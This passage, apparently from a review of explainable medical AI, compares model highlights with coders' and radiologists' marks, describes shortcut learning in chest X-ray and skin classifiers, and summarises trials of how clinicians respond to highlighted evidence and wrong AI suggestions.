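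A model can therefore highlight a good passage and still get no credit, because the coder marked the same word elsewhere in the record. Cheng and colleagues measured this effect with a network trained on the coders' marks. Its F1 was 43.0% when the highlighted words had to be in the same place as the coder's, and 56.8% when the same words counted anywhere. Counting words anywhere can also give credit wrongly, for example when the model highlights "hr" meaning "hour" and the coder marked "hr" meaning "heart rate".

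The network was much better at finding single words than phrases. In a sample of 50 passages, it exactly matched 30 of the 33 single words, such as "asthma", but only 3 of the 17 longer phrases. It often found only part of a phrase, such as "peptic" instead of "peptic ulcer disease". That would show a coder where to look in the chart, but it does not state a diagnosis on its own.

### Matching the coders without learning from their marks

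Having experts mark passages is expensive, and each new version of the code list needs newly marked passages. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) therefore tried to train models on the codes alone and still produce highlights as good as those from models trained on marked passages.

Their method, AttInGrad, multiplies two scores for each word. The first is the attention weight the model gives the word when it predicts a particular code. The second combines the word's internal representation with the gradient, which estimates how much a small change to that representation would change the prediction. AttInGrad highlights a word only if both scores are fairly high. For some models, Edin and colleagues also used token masking, which hides about 90% of a text and trains the model to make the same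 predictions from the rest.

The methods were tested on 61 discharge summaries, and the results were averaged over ten training runs. A model would get an F1 of about 40% if the coder marked two words, the model highlighted three, and one word was in common.

| Highlighting method | Training | Overlap with coders (F1) | Codes with nothing highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Codes only | 36.6% | 21.1% |
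| Attention | Codes and coders' marks | 42.2% | 13.5% |
| AttInGrad | Codes only | 41.5% | 3.0% |
| AttInGrad | Codes only, with token masking | 41.9% | 2.8% |
| AttInGrad | Codes and coders' marks | 43.0% | 1.2% |

Without the coders' marks, the new method did about as well as attention did with them. Most of the improvement came from AttInGrad, since token masking added only 0.4 points. But Beckh and colleagues note that the method still uses some of the coders' marks to set the score a word must reach before the program highlights it.

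Edin and colleagues also tested faithfulness by masking words. The highlights from AttInGrad with token masking had a higher comprehensiveness drop than those from attention with the coders' marks, and about half the sufficiency drop. Two methods with nearly the same overlap can thus differ considerably in how well their highlights reproduce the model's prediction. Part of the difference may arise because the methods were tested on different models, which assign different probabilities to the full text.

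### How often the highlighted passage supports the code

An overlap of about 42% may still be enough for a reviewer who needs only a pointer to the right line. Beckh and colleagues counted how often the best of these models highlighted at least one word the coders had marked. The model trained on the coders' marks did so in roughly 80% of cases. Two of the researchers then read the highlights that shared no words with the coders' marks, and judged that 46% of them meant the same as the coders' marks. Together, these figures suggest that the model highlighted something like the coders' evidence in nearly nine cases out of ten.

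The actual share of highlights that support the code could be quite different. One shared word may not be enough to support the code, as with "peptic". The researchers who judged the meanings also had only basic medical knowledge and saw the highlighted words without their context.

The coders' own passages don't always support the code either. For a code meaning that the patient used to be dependent on nicotine, one coder marked "in the distant past". The rest of the sentence recorded that the patient had smoked a pack a day for seven years, but the marked words don't mention smoking. The coder had read the whole sentence, so the passage may have seemed complete. A model that highlighted exactly these words would match the coder, but a reviewer couldn't use them to check the code.

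A more serious problem is that the test covered only codes that the coders had assigned. The model had failed to predict the code in 212 of the 586 cases (36%), so many of its highlights were for codes it would not have suggested. Reviewers most need highlights for the codes that the model suggests wrongly, but the test left all of these out because no coder had marked evidence for them.

Beckh and colleagues found that the models were more likely to have missed the code when they highlighted fewer words, so a short highlight is a warning sign. But this is a pattern across many cases, and a short highlight can still be right, as "asthma" often was.

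Some highlights contained indirect evidence, such as a treatment or a related condition. For shingles, the models picked out the name of the disease and also "acyclovir", a drug that treats it. For depression, they picked out "anxiety", which often occurs with it. Such words can have fairly high precision, because doctors rarely prescribe a drug for no reason. But acyclovir also treats other infections, so a reviewer who saw only the drug's name could not confirm shingles.

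Large language models can quote a passage for each code instead of highlighting words by their scores. A program can easily check that the quotation appears in the record. A coder then has to decide whether it supports the code, and whether an exception or negation elsewhere in the record cancels it. Comparing the quotations with the passages coders marked in MDACE would measure overlap, but not how often the quotations pass these checks, which appears to be an open question.

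*Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding* (Tangudomkit, Chairat and Chaichulee, 2026) reviewed 24 studies published between 2020 and 2025. It found that large language models still assigned codes less consistently than more specialised networks, and listed explainability among the priorities for future research. A quotation may also be unfaithful, because a language model that reads the whole record can quote a passage that supports the code but did not lead the model to choose it.

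### Why agreement with coders is not faithfulness

High agreement with coders is good evidence that highlights are plausible, but a researcher can raise the agreement without changing the model or its predictions. Edin and colleagues found that attention often gave high scores to punctuation and other tokens without letters or numbers. When they set those scores to zero, the overlap with the coders rose from 36.5% to 40.2%.

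The new highlights may even have been less faithful. Edin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information about the surrounding words in tokens such as commas and uses it to predict the code. If so, a high score on a comma accurately showed where the model had stored information, although it looked like an error to a coder.

Training on the coders' marks may have a similarly superficial effect. It raised the overlap for attention from 36.6% to 42.2%, but the overlap for the method based only on gradients just from 31.6% to 32.0%. If the model had learned to use better evidence, both methods should have improved. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the codes were also about as accurate with this training (an F1 of 58.1%) as without it (58.3%). The training seems mostly to have moved the attention weights onto words that coders tend to mark.

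Low agreement can be more useful than high agreement. If a model uses "acyclovir" to predict shingles, a faithful method should highlight the drug, even though this lowers its score against the coders. A method that left out the drug would score higher, but the hospital would be less likely to discover that the model might code shingles for a patient with a different infection. Edin and colleagues therefore recommend first making the highlights more faithful, then changing the model if it turns out to use the wrong evidence.

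## Medical images checked against radiologists' marks and across hospitals

A radiologist can outline a finding on a chest X-ray much as a coder marks a phrase in a record. Researchers compare the outline with the region a heat map highlights to test whether the model's evidence is plausible. To test whether it is reliable, they run the model on X-rays from another hospital, or hide the part of the image that shows the disease and check whether a network can still predict it.

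### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) used 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, including fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart and implanted devices. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings separately, which showed how closely the two groups agreed. The collection, CheXlocalize, has become a standard test set.

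Saporta and colleagues trained networks on labels alone, without any outlines, and used seven methods to draw heat maps. The best combination was generally a DenseNet-121 network with Grad-CAM, which adds up the network's late feature maps and gives more weight to those that raise the label's score. They kept the brightest part of each heat map and compared it with the first group's outline:

overlap = area inside both regions ÷ area inside at least one of them

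They also counted a hit if the brightest point fell inside the outline, which is easier to achieve than a high overlap. In one example, the overlap was only 0.078, but the brightest point was still inside the outline.

On average, the heat maps' overlap was 26.6% lower than the second group of radiologists', and their hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where the overlap was 76.2% lower. For consolidation, where fluid or pus fills part of the lung, the heat maps' overlap was 56.1% higher than the second group's, probably because radiologists draw the edges of a hazy area so differently. The two groups of radiologists agreed most on enlarged hearts, but even there their overlap was only 0.72.

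The heat maps were worst for findings that were small, elongated or irregular. This may be partly because Grad-CAM uses a coarse grid. The program stretches 14 by 14 cells over a film about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell is about 143 pixels wide. If a nodule 100 pixels wide lies inside one cell and the heat map highlights exactly that cell, the overlap is 0.49. If the nodule lies where four cells meet and the heat map highlights all four, the overlap is 0.12. Grad-CAM would therefore get a low score on a small nodule even if the network had used nothing else.

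A poor match can mean that the network used the wrong part of the film, or that the heat map failed to show the part it used. Saporta and colleagues point out that their test can't tell which. For implanted devices, the network had an AUC of 0.969, but the brightest point fell on a device only 35.7% of the time. A hospital could reject a good classifier because of a bad heat map. A network that decides from separate patches, like the BagNets described earlier, might solve this problem. *MedicalPatchNet* applies a patch-based design to chest X-rays and compares it with ordinary heat maps on the CheXlocalize outlines.

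The main comparison also left out false alarms, because it covered only films where the finding was present and the network had detected it. The tests on diagnosis codes left them out too. When Saporta and colleagues included the network's mistakes, they found that the overlap tended to rise with the network's confidence, but the correlation was weak (0.285, where 1 is perfect).

### Pointing at the usual place

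The heart is in nearly the same place on every chest film. A heat map that always highlighted it would score well for "enlarged heart", but it would not show whether the heart was enlarged, which also depends on the width of the chest. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) therefore compares heat maps with a baseline that uses only position. The heat maps beat this baseline for only a minority of findings.

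*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) measured hit rates on films from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, the internal source, and from two sources that were new to the models. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

| Source of the films | Marked findings | DenseNet-121, hit rate | ViT-B/16, hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH Clinical Center | 191 | 48.7% | 18.8% |
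| Stanford | 827 | 54.1% | 36.8% |
| Two hospitals in Vietnam | 1,243 | 32.7% | 22.4% |

A second group of radiologists also marked 520 Stanford findings, with a hit rate of 88.8%. On the same findings, the hit rate was 57.5% for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer. The transformer may have done worse because Grad-CAM, which was designed for older convolutional networks, suits transformers less well. DenseNet-121 had a hit rate of 96.4% for enlarged hearts on the NIH films, which the heart's fixed position could largely explain.

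The differences between hospitals are hard to interpret because the mix of findings varied and the radiologists drew boxes in the NIH and Vietnamese data but traced outlines in the Stanford data. A box usually encloses more than an outline and should be easier to hit, so the use of boxes probably doesn't explain the low rates in Vietnam.

### Reports with a box for each finding

Some newer systems write a report and draw a box on the film for each finding, so that a reader can check "small effusion on the left" by looking inside the box. *PadChest-GR* (Coelho de Castro, Bustos and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset for this task, with reports in Spanish and English. Radiologists removed poor-quality films and drew the boxes. *Step-CoT* (2026), which reuses 3,230 of the dataset's frontal films, describes how the dataset links sentences from the reports to labels.

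The box is much easier to check than a heat map, but it may be less closely connected to the model's decision. A heat map is calculated from the network that gave the label, whereas a system trained on radiologists' boxes predicts the box as an additional output. It could draw the box in the right place and still have based the sentence on something else. Masking the inside of the box and generating the report again would be a better test of faithfulness.

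Absent findings are a problem for any such system because there is no region to draw a box around for "no pneumothorax" (no collapsed lung). Saporta and colleagues asked for outlines only where a finding was present, and left the label "no finding" out of their test. A report on a healthy patient may contain only negative sentences, and so have no boxes to check.

For some findings, a small region can still be good evidence that the finding is absent. On an upright film, fluid around the lungs collects first in the lower corners of the chest, so two boxes showing clear corners would make a large effusion unlikely. A positive label can also depend on something missing from a particular place, which a box can mark. Saporta and colleagues note that radiologists recognise a pneumothorax partly by the lack of normal lung texture near the edge of the chest.

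### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

A classifier that puts a box around the right part of the lung may still not work at other hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on the NIH X-rays, the Mount Sinai X-rays or both. The table gives each network's AUC on X-rays that were not used to train it.

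| Trained on | NIH films | Mount Sinai films | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on films from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the combined films, but on each hospital's films it did no better than a network trained only on that hospital's. The high score came largely from telling the hospitals apart. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films. About 91% of the pneumonia films in the combined data came from Mount Sinai, while 80% of the films without pneumonia came from the NIH. Ranking the films by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

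Radiology technicians put a small metal marker in the corner of a film to show left and right, and the markers often differ between hospitals. In the combined data, a marker that identified Mount Sinai would have a precision of 0.34 for pneumonia, compared with about 0.10 for a film picked at random. That would make it useful evidence in the combined data, but it would not help classify films from Indiana.

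Covering the marker would not solve the problem. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the films from the NIH and Mount Sinai. They divided the network's final feature grid into 49 regions. On average, 36 of these regions were each enough to identify an NIH film with at least 95% probability. This suggests that information about the hospital was spread well beyond the marker's corner, though it doesn't prove that 36 separate patches of the film would each be enough, because each region of the grid can depend on much of the film.

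This problem can also occur within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell inpatient films from emergency department films without error. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the computer system stored the emergency films with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common among inpatients (41.1%) than among emergency patients (32.8%).

### Changing only the link between hospital and disease

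A network that can identify the hospital when trained to do so may not use that information to predict pneumonia. To test whether it does, Zech and colleagues built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on films from both | AUC on Indiana films |
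|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more closely a film's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on films from the same two hospitals and the worse it did in Indiana. This held whichever hospital had more pneumonia. It is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the drop between hospitals in the first table, which may partly reflect different labels. Mount Sinai's films were labelled as showing pneumonia even if the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. But the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 films there had pneumonia.

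### When every case comes from one source

At Mount Sinai, most films did not show pneumonia, so a network that relied only on which hospital a film came from would make many mistakes there. In early COVID-19 datasets, the films with the disease and those without it often came from different sources, so a network could avoid such mistakes by recognising the source alone. In an article by the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, Joseph Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding", which lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

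With Alex DeGrave and Su-In Lee, Janizek examined whether COVID-19 classifiers had done this. They built a typical classifier and varied its training to produce hundreds of others, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. The classifiers were less accurate on films from new sources, so the researchers looked for the features responsible. Their 2020 paper, *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, concludes that the classifiers relied on features associated with the source of the films rather than signs of disease.

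Suppose every COVID-19 film has an arrow in the corner and no other film does. The arrow has a precision of 1.0 in that dataset. Testing on new films from the same two sources can't reveal the problem. The dishonest selector in the Merlin-Arthur game can't reveal it either, because it has no healthy film with an arrow to show. Someone has to add films from elsewhere, or notice the arrow and realise it has nothing to do with COVID-19.

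### Chest drains and untreated patients

A pneumothorax happens when air leaks into the space around a lung and the lung collapses. Doctors treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied a DenseNet-121 network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from the NIH. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and found that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no drain.

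The radiologist then checked each pneumothorax film in the test set for a drain and found one in about 80% of them. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Its positive predictions were right 90% of the time in the first group and 60% in the second.

These figures alone do not prove that the network used the drain, because patients with a drain may have had larger, more obvious collapses. A later study, *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), provides better evidence. In two public collections, networks were more confident of a pneumothorax whenever a drain was present, even on films without a pneumothorax, where a larger collapse can't explain the extra confidence.

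The drain has nearly all the properties a rationale should have. It occupies a small part of the film, any doctor can recognise it, and in the archive it strongly predicts the label. However, it is a result of the diagnosis, so it is never there when a new patient needs one. For example, a patient arrives with chest pain, and the first film shows a collapsed lung. A doctor makes the diagnosis and inserts a drain, which appears only on the second film.

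Suppose an archive has 1,000 films showing a pneumothorax, and 800 of them also show a chest drain. A program that looks only for drains would find 80% of the cases but miss all 200 without a drain. Those are the most important cases to find, because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while a treated one is usually much less dangerous.

The drain's precision does not reveal this problem, because it is calculated only on films with a drain. Zech and colleagues warn that in an emergency department, a network might label patients as having no pneumothorax because they have no drain. The harmful evidence is then the *absence* of the drain, much like the missing sticker in the earlier example.

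Testing at another hospital may not expose this shortcut either, since doctors almost everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains. A better test compares films with and without drains. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) also warns that positive labels on films taken after treatment make it hard to judge how many cases a model misses. It therefore repeats its main experiment on a pneumothorax dataset in which a radiologist outlined the collapse itself.

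### Hiding the lesion in stages

In chest films, researchers can compare cases with and without a drain. With skin images, they can cover the disease itself. Bissoto and colleagues, whose networks scored above the dermatologists' benchmark with the lesion covered, removed the lesion in three stages:

1. They blacked out the lesion but left its outline visible.
2. They covered it with a black rectangle just large enough to hide the outline.
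3. They enlarged any smaller rectangle to at least 250 by 250 pixels, in an image of 299 by 299.

The study used 2,594 images from the ISIC Archive, a large public collection, and 872 from a teaching atlas. The networks scored highest on intact images, and their scores started to fall once the lesion was blacked out. At the end, they still exceeded the benchmark AUC of 0.67.

The dermatologists' AUC is a weak benchmark for the atlas because it came from 100 ISIC images, while the atlas contains many textbook examples chosen for teaching. A standard seven-point checklist, which adds up the visible signs of melanoma, reached an AUC of 0.917 on the atlas images.

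The rectangle itself could also have revealed something about the diagnosis, because melanomas are usually larger than harmless moles and the rectangle's size in the second stage matched the lesion's. The third stage removed most of this information, but lesions too large for the 250-pixel square still had bigger rectangles. The rectangle's position also depended on the lesion's. Using an identical rectangle in the same place on every image would be a cleaner test, though it would have to be large enough to cover every lesion.

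Bissoto and colleagues also trained networks on the ISIC images and tested them on the atlas. The scores dropped, but the networks responded similarly to the three stages, so at least some of the information outside the lesion, or in the shape of the rectangle, carried over from one collection to the other. In a separate experiment, giving the networks maps of the patterns that dermatologists look for did not improve the results.

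### A label with no single location

Hiding part of an image stops a classifier from predicting the label only if the evidence is confined to that part. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, found that networks can predict a patient's recorded race from X-rays and other medical images, even after heavy cropping and filtering, so no single patch was necessary for the prediction.

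If many different patches are each enough for the network to assign the label, a heat map could highlight any of them, and choosing one would be somewhat arbitrary. A doctor looking at the highlighted patch would probably not know what to check. The race label also comes from how the patient or a clerk described the patient on a form, so no part of the film could make it true in the way that a tumour makes the label "tumour" true.

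The result matters for other labels because a network that predicts a disease could use race as a shortcut if the disease is more common in one group in the training data. Engineers can't cover the information about race as they can an arrow or a metal marker, because it remains after they have removed most of the image. They can compare the network's errors between groups, but the errors may differ because the groups have different diseases. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* deals with this by sampling the same combinations of findings and labels for every group.

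### Medical questions with the image removed

Many newer models accept a medical image together with a text question. The simplest masking experiment for these models is to remove the entire image. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025) tested six leading models on six widely used medical benchmarks and found that they often still answered correctly without the image.

The text of a benchmark question can contain a lot of the evidence for the answer. Suppose a question describes a tall, thin man of 24 with sudden chest pain and breathlessness, and asks what his X-ray shows. A medical student might choose "pneumothorax" without seeing the X-ray. If a model answered 80% of such questions correctly with the images and 60% without them, the images would add 20 percentage points. With four choices per question, guessing would give 25%, so the text would add 35 points.

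The models may still use an image when they have one, because the text and the image may each be enough to answer the question. The fault may also lie more in the questions than in the models. *The Illusion of Readiness* attributes the problem to benchmarks that reward test-taking tricks, and reports that the models changed their answers after trivial changes to the prompt. In one example, a model answered correctly with the image missing and the choices shuffled.

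The explanations are more worrying, because a model asked to justify an answer without an image could still produce a convincing but invented rationale. We know such a rationale is unfaithful because the model had no image to use. It would be much harder to recognise in a clinic, where the image is present and the description may happen to fit it.

These results are for models from 2025, and later models may have different rates. But *The Illusion of Readiness* warns that newer models may be just as brittle despite higher scores. In 2026, *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* reported that the general and medically adapted models it tested failed on particular findings even when their average accuracy looked good.

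### What an audit can find

These experiments can prove that a classifier relies on a shortcut, but only if someone thinks to test for that shortcut. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for groups of patients on whom a model does badly.

The first method is to list the important groups in advance and label them in the test data. A classifier for hip fractures had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of fractures, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. This method works for groups a doctor can name beforehand. The second method is to have an expert look through the model's mistakes, which is how the radiologist noticed the drains, but an expert can easily miss a rare problem this way. If an expert reviews 300 randomly chosen mistakes and none involves a particular shortcut, that shortcut could still cause about 1% of the mistakes.

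The third is to have a program group the films by the network's internal features and compare the groups' error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the films in a high-error group showed drains, against 84% in a low-error group, which would have given a reviewer a strong hint that drains were linked to the errors. But when Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried the same method on bone X-rays, it barely separated the films with metal implants from the rest (29% against 26%), although the network was much better at recognising abnormal films with implants than abnormal films in general.

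*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that audits based on recorded details, such as age or sex, miss unrecorded ones, including small differences in how a machine produced the image. Training also tends to remove such differences from a network's internal features, so grouping films by those features may not reveal them. The reversed colours of Mount Sinai's emergency department films were obvious on sight, but Zech and colleagues noticed them only when they went through the images by hand.

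## Trials in which clinicians were shown the evidence

The most common argument for highlighting evidence is that it helps clinicians notice when a label is wrong. A trial of this claim needs cases with wrong labels and a comparison group that sees the same labels without highlights. It also has to report clinicians' accuracy separately for right and wrong labels, because a highlight that only makes clinicians agree with the model will raise their accuracy when the model is right and lower it when the model is wrong.

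Wrong suggestions can mislead even specialists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a trial by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The trial did not test highlights, but it shows how large a loss of accuracy they might have to prevent.

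### Heat maps from a biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a biased model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each received written cases of acute respiratory failure, with symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

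Clinicians were 73.0% accurate on the first two cases, which had no AI output. The next six came with a model's ratings, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps. The table gives the change in accuracy from the first two cases, in percentage points.

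| Model | Ratings only | Ratings and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have undone more than half of the harm or added to it. Most of the harm came from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed a condition the patient did not have.

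Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the heat maps highlighted only areas unrelated to the condition, and that the team had expected clinicians to notice. For patients over 80, a map might highlight low bone density. Bones tend to thin with age, so the model could have used them to estimate the patient's age. But a clinician who saw a highlighted bone would have had to work that out and then disregard the model's rating.

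### A marked region or another patient's X-ray

An online trial in 2022 compared two kinds of explanation among 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician looked at eight chest X-rays and, after viewing each one, saw advice from a supposed AI tool, which they could accept, change or reject. The advice was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. One group saw a box around the region that supported the advice, and the other saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis from another patient. Radiologists had prepared all the explanations by hand.

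| Advice | Accuracy with a box | Accuracy with a comparison image | Time on advice with a box | Time on advice with a comparison image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were more accurate than those who didn't. When it was wrong, both groups gave the wrong diagnosis about three quarters of the time, but the trial had too few such cases to detect a modest difference between the groups.

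The boxes saved about four seconds per film, whether or not the advice was right. The researchers also measured "simple trust", which is high when a physician quickly sides with the advice. Boxes increased it for right and wrong advice alike, so some of the time saved may have come from less checking. Over all the films, physicians with boxes were right 75.7% of the time, and they would have been right 75.3% of the time if they had accepted every suggestion.

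The tool also displayed a confidence level. When the advice was right, boxes helped non-radiologists only if the confidence was high and radiologists only if it was low. But the researchers drew tighter boxes for high-confidence advice, so the effect could come from the confidence level or from the tightness of the box. Because every group saw an explanation with the advice, the trial can't show whether boxes are better than no explanation.

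One of the wrong suggestions was "normal", for a film showing a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach has moved up into the chest. Only 10 of the 48 physicians who received this suggestion gave the right diagnosis. As with the tumour-free slide, a physician could check this label only by searching the whole film.

### Heat maps, written explanations or both

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, gave 85 doctors and medical students 80 chest X-rays each. The participants had training in reading X-rays, but most were not radiologists. They saw 20 X-rays with only the model's label, 20 with the label and a heat map, 20 with the label and a written explanation, and 20 with all three. The label was right for 70% of the X-rays.

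Participants' overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but it did when the classifier's label was wrong. They were then 6.2 points less accurate with a written explanation than with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They liked the written explanations best, and thought the model was 17% less accurate with heat maps than with text, although the classifier was the same.

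Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained, separately from whether the label was right. For example, an explanation can correctly describe a hazy area at the base of the lung while the label gives the wrong cause. When the explanation was mostly correct but the label was wrong, participants were 10.1% more likely to accept the label than when they saw no explanation.

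The combination of heat map and text improved accuracy by 6.3 points over no explanation when a good explanation came with a right label or a poor one with a wrong label. With these pairings reversed, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. A highlight that looks wrong whenever the label is wrong can therefore help people catch mistakes. Jabbour's heat maps met this condition and still had little effect. The difference may be partly because Kayser and colleagues asked participants to rate how useful each explanation was, which encouraged them to look at it closely.

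### When the software marks the wrong place, or nothing

Some software marks the finding itself, such as a bulge in an artery that it labels an aneurysm, so a reader can check the label by looking at that spot. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without such marks. Some of the marks were false, including one on an infundibulum, a harmless widening where a small artery begins, which can look like an aneurysm.

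On the scans with false marks, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings "unremarkable" without the software but only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. The same mark gave experts, but not beginners, enough evidence to reject the finding, although each group probably had only three readers.

Readers can also miss a finding because the software has not marked it. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* tested three radiologists on chest X-rays with and without boxes. When the boxes were right, all three were more accurate with them, by between 14 and 22 points. When the software had missed the finding, the results varied:

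| Radiologist | Accuracy without boxes | Accuracy with boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 58.3% |

The second radiologist had accepted 99% of the correct boxes, the highest share of the three, and may have taken a missing box to mean a healthy film. The percentages are consistent with only 12 films in this group, in which case each film would count for about eight percentage points. All three radiologists read the films with boxes first and could have remembered some of them the second time.

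Neither experiment separates the effect of the mark from that of the software's prediction. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a trial that comes closer, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without assistance, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The 0.8-point difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

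### When highlights save time

An explanation can increase the total time spent on a single X-ray. Participants in the trial by Kayser and colleagues spent an average of 36.0 seconds on a film with no explanation, 39.6 with a heat map, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with both.

Highlights save more time when the clinician has a lot to search. In capsule endoscopy, the patient swallows a small camera that films the bowel, and a doctor watches the video and searches it for lesions. *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* reports that boxes around possible lesions cut the average reading time from 17.9 to 13.7 minutes. In patients with suspected bleeding, doctors missed 8 of 447 relevant lesions with the boxes and 77 without them.

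They did this even though 63.4% of the boxes contained no confirmed lesion. In this task, a doctor can probably dismiss a false box quickly. The software only has to mark a lesion in one of the frames that show it, and the doctor then decides what it is. These results support using highlights to find things, but they do not show whether a highlight helps a doctor reject a wrong diagnosis.

### Checking a summary against the record

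A similar experiment with text used AI-written summaries of medical records. *CARE* (2026) describes a tool that flags sentences in the summary that the record may not support, and sentences in the record that the summary may have wrongly left out. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper, carried out 75 reviews and had the flags for about half of them.

Clinicians highlighted 60.3% of the important omissions with the flags and 50.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The share found with the flags rises to 79.0% if it also includes omissions that the tool flagged but the clinician ignored. Clinicians' edits reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points in both groups, so the flags did not measurably improve the final summaries.

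Unsupported sentences are more like wrong labels. The clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of them with the tool and 47% without it. But they edited 51% of the flagged sentences and 58% of the unflagged ones, so the flags probably didn't cause the increase. The reviews took just over 11 minutes with or without the tool.

Clinicians may also accept a flag too readily. *One note in three* (2026) used language models to look for errors in notes drafted by AI scribes, which write up a consultation from its transcript. Each published error comes with quotations as evidence. Two clinicians checked 46 suspected errors and accepted 45 of them, including all 13 that the models had flagged but later rejected. The models may have been too strict, but the paper can't rule out that the clinicians tended to agree with whatever was flagged.

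Quotations are easier to check than a citation to a whole document. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) warns that readers often treat the mere presence of a citation as proof. It tests how well language models support clinical claims with exact quotations, but it uses an automated process in place of a human reader. It appears that no one has yet tested whether a quotation helps a medical coder reject a wrong diagnosis code.

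### Two explanations for the weak results

One explanation is that highlights show which part of the input the model used but not why that part supports the label. Jabbour's trial is the best evidence for this. The heat maps highlighted features that matched the models' known biases, such as bone density, and clinicians still followed the wrong ratings. The aneurysm study is also consistent with this explanation, because the marks showed readers where to look but only the experts reliably recognised what was marked.

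Adding a reason does not necessarily solve the problem. In the trial by Kayser and colleagues, written explanations made people more likely to accept wrong labels. Text helped most when it came with a heat map, perhaps because participants could then compare the stated reason with the highlighted area of the film.

The other explanation is that the highlights were unfaithful, so the trials never tested what happens when clinicians see the evidence a model used. This is plausible for the heat maps in the Kayser trial and the neurosurgeon trial, because both used methods that estimate afterwards which pixels mattered. Kayser and colleagues measured whether the explanations were factually correct, which they note is different from faithfulness. The trial with hand-drawn boxes can't test this explanation, because there was no real model whose evidence the boxes could show.

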